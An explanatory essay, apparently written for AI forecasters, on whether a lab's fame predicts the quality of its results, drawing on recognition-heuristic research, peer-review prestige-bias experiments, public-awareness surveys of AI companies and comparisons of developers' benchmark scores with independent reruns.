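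Suppose that some weak labs advertise heavily while some strong ones work quietly, and $a$ falls to 0.55. You still recognise ten labs, but you get only 55 of the 100 mixed pairs right. Your total is 104.5 out of 190, or 55%, which is below your friend's 60%. To match your friend, you would need $a$ to be about 0.645. You would probably not notice the change, because the ten names would feel just as familiar.

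The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same however many names a person knows, which is rarely true. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore ran a simulation in which a computer program learned German cities in order of how many Chicago students recognised them. The program did worse when it recognised all 83 cities and knew two useful facts about each than when it recognised only 23. The effect shrank as they gave it more facts, but remained even with nine.

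Evidence from people is less dramatic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on large American and German cities, and they got 71.1% right on American cities and 71.4% on German ones. The nearly equal scores are still odd, since the students knew much more about their own country. The psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage had found something similar by accident. He needed easy and hard questions for an experiment and assumed that German students would find German cities easier, but they scored slightly higher on American ones. Other researchers have looked for less-is-more effects without finding them, possibly because the formula predicts small ones in many realistic cases.

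The formula may also be wrong in treating judgments about unfamiliar names as pure guesswork. Dimase (2019), in *Heuristics in Judgment Tasks with Unrecognized Elements*, reanalysed answers from 123 people who had been asked about chess players and recognised none of them. They inferred which players were Russian and something about their ratings from surnames alone. An unfamiliar AI lab's name can similarly hint at its country or parent company.

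Groups can also give a lot of weight to one member's lack of recognition. Torsten Reimer and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos (2004) studied groups of three deciding which of two cities was larger. In some groups, one person recognised only city A, while the other two recognised both cities and thought B was larger. A majority vote would have chosen B, but after discussion most of these groups chose A. If forecasting teams behave the same way, one member saying they have never heard of a lab could outweigh what their colleagues know about it.

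### Tests on real forecasts

City populations are fixed, and anyone can look them up. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* notes that much of this research uses the city-size task and argues that it is hard to know how the results carry over to new, more uncertain situations. Forecasts of sports results, elections and share prices are a better comparison for AI, because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made.

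Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal (1997) asked 50 Turkish and 54 British students to predict 32 matches in the FA Cup, an English football competition. The Turkish students knew very little about English football but were right 63% of the time, against 66% for the British students. When one team was completely unfamiliar to the Turkish students and the other was at least somewhat familiar, they chose the familiar team in 627 of 662 cases.

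Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings (2006) expected name recognition to fail at predicting tennis matches. Players rise and fall quickly, so they may be past their best by the time they are famous, and people tend to know players from their own country. The two researchers asked German amateur players which of the men in the 2004 Wimbledon singles they had heard of, then ranked the men by how many amateurs recognised them. Picking the better-known man in each match gave the right winner 72% of the time. The tournament's own seedings were right 69% of the time and two official rankings 66% and 68%. The lead over the seedings was about four of the 127 matches and could easily be luck, but recognition was at least about as good as the expert rankings. Benjamin Scheibehenne and Arndt Bröder (2007) got similar results at Wimbledon a year later.

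Recognition also predicted elections well in studies by Julian Marewski and colleagues (2010). Its validity was 0.80 for political candidates. For parties, it was 0.92 when people knew more than the name of the party they recognised, and 0.68 when they knew only the name. Recognising only a name may therefore be weaker evidence than recognition is on average.

Elections are also an unusually favourable case for relying on recognition. Voters may choose a candidate partly because they know the name, so publicity can help cause the result that recognition predicts. Fame does not affect whether an AI model solves a mathematics problem.

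Studies disagree on whether name recognition helps investors pick stocks. Goldstein and Gigerenzer cite a 1999 study they co-authored, in which portfolios of well-known companies on average matched or beat the market, major mutual funds and less recognised shares in both the United States and Germany. Michael Boyd (2001) repeated the test in a falling market and got disappointing returns. Patric Andersson and Tim Rakow (2007) found no support for using name recognition as a general way to beat the market. One likely reason for the weaker results is that investors already know which companies are famous and share prices reflect this, so a large, successful company isn't necessarily a good investment at its current price.

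### Whether people ignore everything else

Goldstein and Gigerenzer argue that people using the heuristic choose the name they recognise regardless of what else they know about it, which is a stronger claim than that people tend to choose familiar names. In their basic experiment, 22 Chicago students compared German cities and chose the recognised one 90% of the time on average. This does not establish that the students ignored other facts, because those facts may have supported the same choice.

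They therefore taught 21 other students a fact that could be a reason not to choose a city they recognised. Nine of Germany's 30 largest cities had a team in the top football division, and in 78% of pairs the city with a team was larger than the one without. The students then had to choose the larger of two cities, one they had never heard of and one they recognised but had just learned had no team. They chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases.

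The football fact was weak evidence, however. By the paper's own figures, an unrecognised city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, in which case it had a 78% chance of being the larger city. Otherwise the odds were even. Overall, on the football fact alone, the unrecognised city had only a 56% chance of being larger. A student who considered both facts and reasonably trusted recognition more would have made the same choice as one who ignored football.

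Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth (2006) used a stronger fact. They taught German participants whether certain American cities had international airports, which was a better guide to population than recognition. Participants chose the recognised city 98% of the time when it had an airport, 95% when they had no information about one, and 82% when they knew it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein obtained each participant's answers and found that most still chose the recognised city at least 97% of the time when it had no airport, so a minority had brought the average down. Pachur, Bröder and Marewski (2008) gave participants three facts against the recognised city, and about half the participants still chose it every time.

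Other critics questioned whether recognition matters much. Daniel Oppenheimer (2003) asked Stanford students which was larger, an invented place such as "Heingjing" or a real one such as Chernobyl or nearby Cupertino. They chose the real place less than half the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that recognition has no measurable validity when some of the cities don't exist, and that the heuristic doesn't apply when people already know the answer. This seems reasonable for Cupertino, since Stanford students probably knew it was small. Similarly, a forecaster who knows a lab only because it published a misleading score has no reason to treat its fame as a good sign.

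Ben Newell and David Shanks (2004) made names familiar by repeating them during the experiment and showed participants the other facts on screen. Participants relied on recognition less often than in most other studies. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that their theory covers names people have met in ordinary life and facts they have to recall from memory. A forecaster reading a table of benchmark scores has the facts in front of them, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein would not expect the heuristic to describe what the forecaster does. It fits better when someone hears about a result in conversation and has to react without looking anything up.

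Benjamin Hilbig and Pohl found signs that people use more than recognition. In one of their experiments, participants chose the recognised city in 82% of pairs when it was the right answer and in 76% when it was wrong. Someone relying only on recognition would have no way to tell these cases apart. In another experiment, participants decided faster when they knew more about the recognised city, which is surprising if they were ignoring that knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein answer that people recognise the names of large cities more quickly and tend to know most about those cities, which could explain the faster decisions. They call the gap between 82% and 76% slight and say it is unclear what extra knowledge was involved.

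Hilbig and his colleagues also object to counting how often people choose the recognised option, because people may choose it for other reasons. They developed a statistical model that tries to distinguish choices based on recognition alone from those that also draw on other knowledge. Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*, used a model of this type to study how the experience of recognising a name affects use of the rule. Marewski and other supporters of the heuristic, including Goldstein and Gigerenzer, tested it against five models that combine recognition with other facts, and none of the five predicted people's answers better.

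According to a correction notice, the studies in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's 2002 paper overlap with ones they had already published elsewhere, so readers should also avoid counting them twice. Together, the experiments suggest that many people stick with a name they know even when they have good evidence against it, while others adjust. Some of those who stick with the name may have considered the evidence and trusted recognition more, so the experiments do not establish that they ignored it.

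### When both names are familiar

If you recognise both options, you need another rule. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe one called take-the-best. You rank the cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer, then check them in order. As soon as a cue favours one option, you choose that option and ignore the rest of the cues.

Suppose you want to know which of two famous labs has the better model for software repair. You decide that the best cue is an independent score on a held-out test, and the next best is the rank of each lab's previous model. If one model's independent score is clearly higher, you choose that model and stop. If nobody has tested the models independently, you compare the previous ones. This method, called take-the-best, was about as accurate as multiple regression, a standard statistical method, at comparing German cities. It tends to do well when the cues overlap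 so much that checking more of them adds little. AI benchmarks that measure similar skills may overlap in this way, but someone would have to measure how reliable each cue is before you could put much trust in their order.

When you recognise both names but one comes to mind faster, the fluency heuristic is to infer that the faster one has the higher value. For example, someone who has heard of the tennis players Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo, but knows nothing else about them, might bet on Roddick because his name is quicker to recognise. By 2010, Roddick had won 24 of the 25 sets they had played. Publicity is probably an even bigger problem for this rule than for simple recognition, because once you have heard of a lab, more advertising no longer affects whether you recognise it but can keep making its name come to mind faster.

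A familiar name can also change how people judge the evidence. Wayne Hoyer and Steven Brown (1990) ran a taste test with three jars of peanut butter. Without brand labels, most people preferred the high-quality one. When it had an unfamiliar brand name, 20% chose it, while 73% chose a low-quality peanut butter with a familiar name. Even when all three jars contained the same peanut butter, 75% preferred the one with the familiar label. We can't tell whether people trusted the label over their own taste or whether the label changed what they tasted. A forecaster who tries two AI systems and knows which is which could have the same problem.

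### What a famous AI lab's name tells a forecaster

Two surveys from 2026 measured how many Americans had heard of the main AI companies and products, a question similar to the one Serwe and Frings asked about tennis players. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March about company names. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about AI products and usually showed the company's name alongside.

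| Company and product | Had heard of the company (March) | Had heard of the product (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | 96% | 83% |
| Microsoft, Copilot | At least 92% | 66% |
| Meta, Meta AI or Llama | At least 92% | 67% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 74% | 90% |
| Anthropic, Claude | 47% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 31% |
| xAI, Grok | 15% | 51% |

Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros, a company that Alvarez and colleagues had made up, so few people were ticking names at random. But recognition depended on which name people saw. 15% had heard of xAI, while 51% had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". The surveys covered different groups at different times, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Google, Microsoft and Meta were also famous long before they released chatbots, so recognition of those companies is weak evidence about their AI.

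Awareness did not match capability rankings very well. Claude was only joint fifth in awareness among the products, yet OpenAI's own launch table put Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. From the March percentages, between 27% and 53% of voters must have heard of OpenAI but not Anthropic, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. At most 26% had heard of Anthropic but not OpenAI. Anyone in the larger group who followed the recognition heuristic would have chosen OpenAI, which would have been wrong on that index but right on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra was well ahead of Claude Opus 5.

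One pair of companies is not enough to calculate a recognition validity, and the result would also depend on which labs are on the list. If the list included every organisation that has trained a language model, fame would probably be a good guide, because most of the obscure ones cannot afford to compete with Google or OpenAI. Fame would probably be a much worse guide among the few labs at the top, since all of them have strong models and their fame differs for other reasons. Alvarez and colleagues mention that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense had made big headlines. Such coverage can make a company better known without any change in its models.

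Most AI forecasters will have heard of all the companies in the table, so they cannot use recognition to rank them. The rule could still apply when an unknown lab claims to have beaten a famous one. However, the heuristic depends on a fair sample of pairs, and forecasters do not come across such claims at random. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences outside the United States about Detroit and Milwaukee, some people who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it because they suspected a trick question. Forecasters have a better reason to be suspicious, because most results from obscure labs get no attention and the few that spread widely do so because they are surprising. Some are surprising because the lab has built something unusually good, and others because the score is wrong. Forecasters could not use a recognition validity measured across all labs to judge which is more likely.

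Even if recognition were right in 80% of comparisons, it would not tell a forecaster how far ahead the better-known lab was.

A familiar lab name may help forecasters judge whether a model is strong, but there is no obvious reason it should help them judge whether a published score is correct. Similarly, a familiar city name can help people guess the city's population but not its distance from the centre of Switzerland. Labs with powerful models get into the news, so a strong model plausibly makes a lab better known. Accurate reporting is less likely to do so, because newspapers rarely cover a score for turning out to be right. They do cover scores that look wrong, as they did with Meta's Llama 4.

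## How knowing the author changes judgements of the same work

The LEAP explanations could not show how much a lab's name affected forecasters, but experiments on scientific papers have measured the effect of an author's name. In peer review, a journal or conference asks experts to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. These reviewers rarely repeat the experiments, so they take part of the work on trust, much as forecasters do with a benchmark score. Some journals and conferences show reviewers who wrote the paper, and others hide it. Researchers can test the effect of the names by sending the same paper to reviewers under both conditions and comparing their verdicts.

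### What happens when reviewers see a famous name

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how seeing the authors' identities affects reviews, using 500 submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and assigned each paper two reviewers from each group. Only one group could see the authors' names and affiliations in the review system.

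They then looked at papers that reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names had rated equally well, and estimated how much a famous author or institution raised the odds of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who could see them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column shows what a 25% chance would become with each multiplier.

| The paper has an author who is | Papers | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval | A 25% chance becomes |
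|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 41% |
| Famous | 81 | 1.63 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 35% |
| At a top-50 university for computer science | 135 | 1.58 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 34% |

"Famous" here meant having at least three papers at earlier WSDM conferences and at least 100 publications overall. The effect was largest for technology companies, the group most like AI labs.

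These multipliers may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the ratings of reviewers who couldn't see names, but those ratings were rough, with a correlation of only 0.38 between two such reviewers' ratings of the same paper. If famous authors wrote better papers in ways that these reviewers missed, the multipliers would include that difference in quality as well as the effect of the name. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired the author's work.

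Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by sending a single manuscript to reviewers at a finance journal. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. At the time, Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. They report that 23% of reviewers who saw only Smith's name recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

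In *What's in a name?*, Palan (2023) and the other experimenters sent 3,299 invitations to review and received 534 reports. Among people who answered, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. A name in the invitation could therefore change who took part, so the experimenters based their main comparison on people who saw a name only on the manuscript.

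Reviewers who saw different names were therefore judging identical work, and the gap of 42 points is far too large to be chance. It is unclear how typical the gap is. The manuscript was 54 pages long and a little unorthodox, which the experimenters wanted because reviewers would be unlikely to agree that it was excellent or hopeless. A name probably matters less when a paper is plainly good or bad. Reviewers also knew they were in a study because they had to consent. Palan notes that the two authors differ in ethnicity as well as fame.

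Tomkins and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve papers to the psychology journals that had already published them, using invented authors and institutions. The journals recognised three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Because Peters and Ceci did not also resubmit papers under the original names, some of those rejections may reflect inconsistent reviewing. In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal a made-up study that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as authors. Reviewers who saw those names were significantly more favourable than those who did not.

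### Prestige as bias and prestige as evidence

One explanation for these results is the halo effect, in which a good general impression of a person or organisation makes people rate their specific qualities more highly. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* treats the term as another name for prestige bias. The finance experiment fits this explanation. Reviewers saw the same data and conclusions whichever name was on the title page. They answered six specific questions about the manuscript, such as whether the data supported its conclusions and whether its information was new, and Palan reports that their answers followed a similar pattern to their recommendations.

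A reviewer may be right to trust a famous author more. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* credits the sociologist Robert Merton with the idea that an outstanding scientist's reputation reflects how others judge the average quality of the scientist's past work. That makes it a reasonable prior for judging the next paper.

Suppose two universities each submit 100 papers, and 40 from the first and 20 from the second are good. Reviewers approve 70% of good papers and 30% of weak ones. They approve 46 papers from the first university, 28 of them good, and 38 from the second, 14 of them good. An approved paper is therefore 61% likely to be good if it comes from the first university and 37% likely if it comes from the second. It makes sense to trust the first university's papers more, even though this is unfair to the good papers from the second.

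The author's name should matter less when reviewers can judge the work well. If they approved 95% of good papers and only 5% of weak ones, the chances that an approved paper is good would be 93% and 83%, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 10. The name should also count only once, so a reviewer who has already read a weak argument generously because of the author's reputation should not add further trust for the same reason.

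*The cases for and against double-blind reviews* suggests testing whether well-known authors do equally well when reviewers can't see their names, as they should if they succeed only because their research is better. They often do worse, so names seem to have some influence of their own. However, they would also do worse if reviewers were using names sensibly, because hiding a name removes evidence in the author's favour.

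A better test is to track how the papers fare after review. Hiding authors' names should lead to worse choices if the names help reviewers recognise good research, and to equal or better choices if they only mislead reviewers. Names could also help in some cases and mislead in others, leaving little overall difference.

### Whether names helped reviewers choose better papers

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, followed papers for five years. She randomly divided 245 reviewers for a computational neuroscience conference into a group that saw authors' names and a group that did not. Each of the 657 submissions went to two reviewers from each group, and reviewers could not bid for submissions. They scored each one from 1 to 10 after seeing only an abstract and a two-page summary.

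| Applicant | Average score, names shown | Average score, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| From a top-20 university | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| From a lower-ranked university | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |

Hiding names lowered the scores of well-placed applicants and hardly changed those of other applicants. The score gap between students and non-students shrank by about two thirds. The gap between universities shrank by about a third, but that change was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several groups.

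Uchida then compared the papers that would have been accepted on each group's scores alone. The two sets had similar numbers of later citations, and she could rule out an average loss of more than about five citations from hiding names. Since the average submission had about 26 citations, a loss of up to a fifth remains possible. The two groups' scores also predicted which papers would be cited most equally well.

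The similar quality of the two sets is weaker evidence than it appears. Hiding names would have replaced about 30% of the accepted papers, but Uchida estimates that chance differences between reviewers account for around 25 of those 30 percentage points. Names therefore changed only a small part of the programme, so average quality could not have changed much even if names were useful. The equal accuracy of the scores is better evidence because it covers all the submissions.

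Uchida also found that papers from lower-ranked universities received about 12 fewer citations than papers from the top 20, after allowing for subfield and other facts about the authors. When she also accounted for the content of the submissions, using scores from reviewers who could not see names, the difference fell to about two. The university's name was therefore a fair guide to future citations for someone who had not read the summary, but most of what it indicated was visible in the summary. The remaining difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 12 fewer citations to eight more, so reviewers may still have learned something from the name.

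Reviewers can also use an author's name to judge something other than the research. In a second experiment at the same conference, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how papers would turn out. They expected students' papers to receive about five fewer citations than comparable papers by others, whereas the real gap in her first experiment was about half a citation. The prediction looks too pessimistic, although the difference could be chance. Reviewers also expected students to give less engaging talks, and this explained much more of the gap in scores than the expected citations did. A conference has good reason to care about talks, but a score lowered for that reason does not show that the reviewer thought the paper was worse.

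A similar experiment found even more disagreement between reviewers. Timothy Pleskac and colleagues had more than 100 reviewers assess 530 conference submissions. For each paper, at least three reviewers saw the names and at least three did not. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), fewer than half of the top-rated papers in one group were also top-rated in the other. Neither group's ratings strongly predicted outcomes such as talk quality and later publication. Differences between individual reviewers had by far the strongest effect, whether or not they saw names.

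Pleskac's team and Uchida both found that reviewers who saw names were not clearly better at spotting successful papers. But names helped first authors who were PhD students in Pleskac's experiment and put students at a disadvantage in Uchida's. The direction of the effect can evidently differ between research communities, so forecasters may not react to names in the same way as either group.

### Evidence from AI conferences

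The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) compared papers from before and after the change. They split each year's papers into three equal groups by author prestige, measured by citations. Scores fell for the most prestigious third and did not change significantly for the others. This matches Uchida's experiment, where well-placed authors received a bonus when their names were shown. Acceptances hardly changed, probably because many of the prestigious papers were good enough to be accepted without the bonus.

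Reviewers disagreed with each other more after the change, possibly because a famous name had given them something easy to agree on. If so, agreement between experts who all know which lab produced a result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that agreement may come from the lab's name.

Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations within two years than those it rejected in 2017. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers got better at rejecting weak work once they could not see authors' names. But the two years also differed in when authors posted their papers. In 2017, 12% of papers first appeared online after the conference's decision, compared with 55% in 2018. Papers posted only after a rejection may have attracted fewer readers regardless of their quality. Sun and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may have become harsher on novel work,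 which often takes longer to gather citations.

Hiding authors' names is difficult when they post their papers online before the review. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) studied language-processing conferences, including about 1,900 reviews. Reviewers who said they knew who the authors were scored papers from elite institutions 0.43 standard deviations higher, but did not give higher scores to papers from elsewhere. They also wrote lower-quality reviews. The study did not randomly assign which reviewers knew the authors, so other differences between reviewers may have contributed. Still, knowing the authors would not explain the higher scores on its own, because it should also have helped papers from less prestigious institutions.

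*Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that area chairs, the senior researchers who make the final decisions after reading the reviews, favoured prestigious institutions. The study compared borderline ICLR papers with similar ratings and content, from a set of 5,313. Papers from high-ranking institutions had 0.82 times the odds of acceptance of their matches (95% interval 0.67 to 1.00), or 0.83 times under stricter matching (0.64 to 1.07). Both estimates suggest a penalty for prestige but are too uncertain to establish one. Area chairs may have been correcting for reviewers who had guessed the authors and been generous, though the study could not observe this.

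### Why citations are a poor measure of quality

Most of these comparisons use citations to decide which papers turned out well, and an author's fame attracts citations. In 1968 Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect. If researchers cite a paper partly because they know its author, citations will make prestige look like a better guide to quality than it is.

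Uchida's main result is more convincing because citations should have favoured the papers that reviewers chose when they could see names. The papers chosen without names still did about as well, so their true quality may even have been higher than that of the others. She repeated part of her analysis after raising the citation counts of traditionally lower-scoring groups by 20%. Reviewers' mistaken beliefs then explained slightly more of the gap between students and others.

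The same problem affects the 12-citation gap between universities. Some of the gap may exist because a top university brings its researchers more attention, in which case its name predicted fame as well as quality. Conference acceptance could also have brought extra citations, but Uchida found no significant difference in citations between papers just above and just below the cut-off.

Prestige is also hard to measure. *Metrics and methods* analysed 2,439 papers from 56 computer systems conferences. Leading authors at conferences that showed names were more prestigious than those at conferences that hid them when judged by number of publications, but less prestigious when judged by citations per paper. A researcher could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on the measure chosen. AI labs are similarly hard to rank, since public awareness, scientific citations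 and past benchmark results would each put them in a different order.

### From papers to benchmark scores

Forecasters usually know less about an AI result than reviewers know about a paper. The finance reviewers had the whole manuscript and Uchida's had two pages, whereas a forecaster may have only a headline number and the lab's name. In that case, it can be reasonable to give the name more weight. In Uchida's data, the university's name was most useful to someone who had not yet read the summary. Once forecasters have read how the lab ran the test, they should rely on the name less, because they can now see for themselves some of what it suggested.

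Like recognition validity, the usefulness of an author's name may depend on the question. Reviewers were judging whether research was good enough to publish, and a famous author's earlier papers are relevant to that. None of these experiments checked whether famous authors report more accurate numbers, which forecasters often need to know.

The halo effect can persist even when people have detailed information. Smith's name changed the verdicts of paid reviewers who had 54 pages to read. A forecaster who reads a lab's full technical report may still interpret its gaps more kindly because the lab is famous. To reduce this risk, the forecaster can ask a colleague to remove the names of the lab and the model, then judge the test before finding out whose it was. This would often fail for well-publicised results, because the forecaster can recognise the model from its score, just as reviewers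 can identify who wrote a paper that has been posted online.

Averaging several people's judgements reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. Tomkins and colleagues calculated that the reliability of a rating rises from 0.38 for one reviewer who can't see authors' names to 0.63 for the average of four. But if most forecasters trust the same famous lab too much, their median forecast will also give its results too much weight.

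People who study peer review have to rely on measures like citations, which depend partly on fame. Forecasters have an advantage because someone else can often rerun the same benchmark and compare the scores.

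## How labs' reported scores compare with independent reruns

If outsiders can usually reproduce some labs' scores but not others', knowing which lab reported a score helps a forecaster judge whether it is right. Two projects have compared developers' scores with independent ones and found gaps of quite different sizes.

### Eight models on a science quiz

Epoch AI checked developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 questions. For each developer, it picked the best model it had tested and compared the score in the developer's paper, release post or documentation with the average from its own runs.

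| Model | Developer | Reported score | Independent score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
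| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | Mistral | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error is the uncertainty in the independent score, in percentage points. A gap counts as statistically significant here if it is more than about twice the standard error, and all eight gaps are well below that. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Even Meta's gap is well within what chance could produce, although the company had drawn criticism for entering a special version of Llama 4 in a public chatbot ranking.

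With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a single model's gap would have to reach roughly four to six points before the test flagged it. A lab that added three points to every score would usually pass the test. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per lab, so it provides little evidence about a lab's smaller models or its results on other benchmarks.

Averaging the gaps gives a more sensitive check. Mistral never published a GPQA score, and the figure in the table came from a third party whose results the company endorsed, so it should be left out. The other seven gaps average 1.1 points in the developers' favour. The standard error of that average is:

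$$\frac{\sqrt{2.8^2+3.2^2+2.6^2+2.2^2+2.0^2+2.7^2+3.2^2}}{7} \approx 1.0$$

This gives a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. The labs may have overstated their scores by a few points or not at all, but an average overstatement of five points on this test looks unlikely.

The calculation assumes that the developers' own figures contain no random error, that errors for different models are unrelated, and that the independent set-up did not make scores systematically too low or too high. It probably also overstates the uncertainty. A score of 72% from one pass through 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, mostly because of which questions happen to be on the test. The developers used the same questions, so much of that error should cancel in the gap between the two scores. The seven gaps vary less than the standard errors would suggest, with a standard deviation of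 only 1.0. An interval based on that spread runs from about 0.2 to 2.1 points, which would mean a small but real excess, but seven models are too few to show which interval is better.

Independent testers also differ from each other. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured GPT-5 at 86.9% and DeepSeek R1 at 72.6% on a test it labels simply GPQA. Both scores are higher than the developers' own, so by CAISI's results, both companies would appear to have slightly understated their models' performance.

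### A larger project and a larger gap

*About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) describes a much broader comparison, carried out during a fellowship with SPAR, a research programme on AI safety and governance. The comparison covers 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. Each pair contains a developer's score and an independent evaluator's score for the same model on the same benchmark. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports that the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval: 3.51 to 6.55).

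The matching was difficult because sources use different names for the same model and the same benchmark. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model grouped the names, and further checks were made for differences in version and method. Where a source didn't describe its method, language models judged whether two tests were comparable. Developers often omit those details, so some pairs may compare different set-ups. The 95% interval does not account for such mismatches.

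The project's own audit found 27 problems with its methods. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of model versions, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The project's pages also disagree on some figures. One page lists 447 models and 291 benchmarks, while another lists 449 and 350. A third presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. These problems make the exact size of the excess doubtful. They cast less doubt on whether there is an excess, because random matching errors would raise some gaps and lower others.

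### Why the two findings can both hold

The average gap between reported and rerun scores can be large even when most gaps are small. If developers overstated eight out of ten scores by one point and the other two by 21 points, the average overstatement would be five points, but a forecaster who checked one score at random would usually find a gap of one point. These numbers are invented, but SPAR describes the real gaps as skewed towards overstatement.

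How much the test setup affects a score also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that on simple tests such as GPQA Diamond, the wording of the prompt typically makes little difference to modern reasoning models. On long tasks that require tools, the wording matters more, and the harness matters most.

One large difference is for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a score of 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, while CAISI measured 56.2%, which is 15.1 points lower. Changing only the harness has moved this model's score on the same benchmark by up to 15 points, and Moonshot AI used its own harness, which it had adapted from a public one by rewriting the instructions and limiting how much text some tools could return. The gap therefore does not show that Moonshot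 AI misreported anything, but a forecaster should not assume that the model would score 71.3% in someone else's harness.

The two projects also chose models differently. Donahue's pairs are not limited to each lab's best model, and the same model can appear in several pairs. A lab's best model gets the most outside attention, which gives the lab a reason to be careful with that model's score.

### How honest testers reach different numbers

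Reported scores and independent reruns also differed for earlier models. For years, developers advertised their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* examines why Meta's first LLaMA models had significantly different MMLU scores on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. The two teams had run the test with different code, and Stanford University had a third version of that code.

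Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticises Google for comparing Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 when the two models were tested differently. Gemini Ultra's test used step-by-step reasoning and a more elaborate procedure, while GPT-4 was only given five example questions with answers first. HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, reran many models with one prompt format, and models with higher self-reported scores were more likely to do worse in the rerun. Some of that could be exaggeration, but luck would produce the same pattern, because a very high score is more likely to have benefited from luck that a second test will probably not repeat.

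OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o made a similar comparison. It listed the model's MMLU score with step-by-step reasoning, 88.7%, beside rivals' scores without it. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the rivals' method. The 88.7% figure was accurate and OpenAI disclosed the difference in method in a caption, but the comparison still gave GPT-4o an unfair advantage of 1.5 points.

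Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much bigger gap. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond when it released an updated version in October 2024, but Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three standard errors. Epoch AI attributes it to different evaluation settings, but says testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Without those details, an outsider can't trace the exact cause.

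A gap can also arise when a lab tries several reasonable settings and reports the best score. Suppose a lab tries five equally good prompts, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points above the true value. An outsider who uses one standard prompt will usually get a lower score, even though the lab ran every test correctly.

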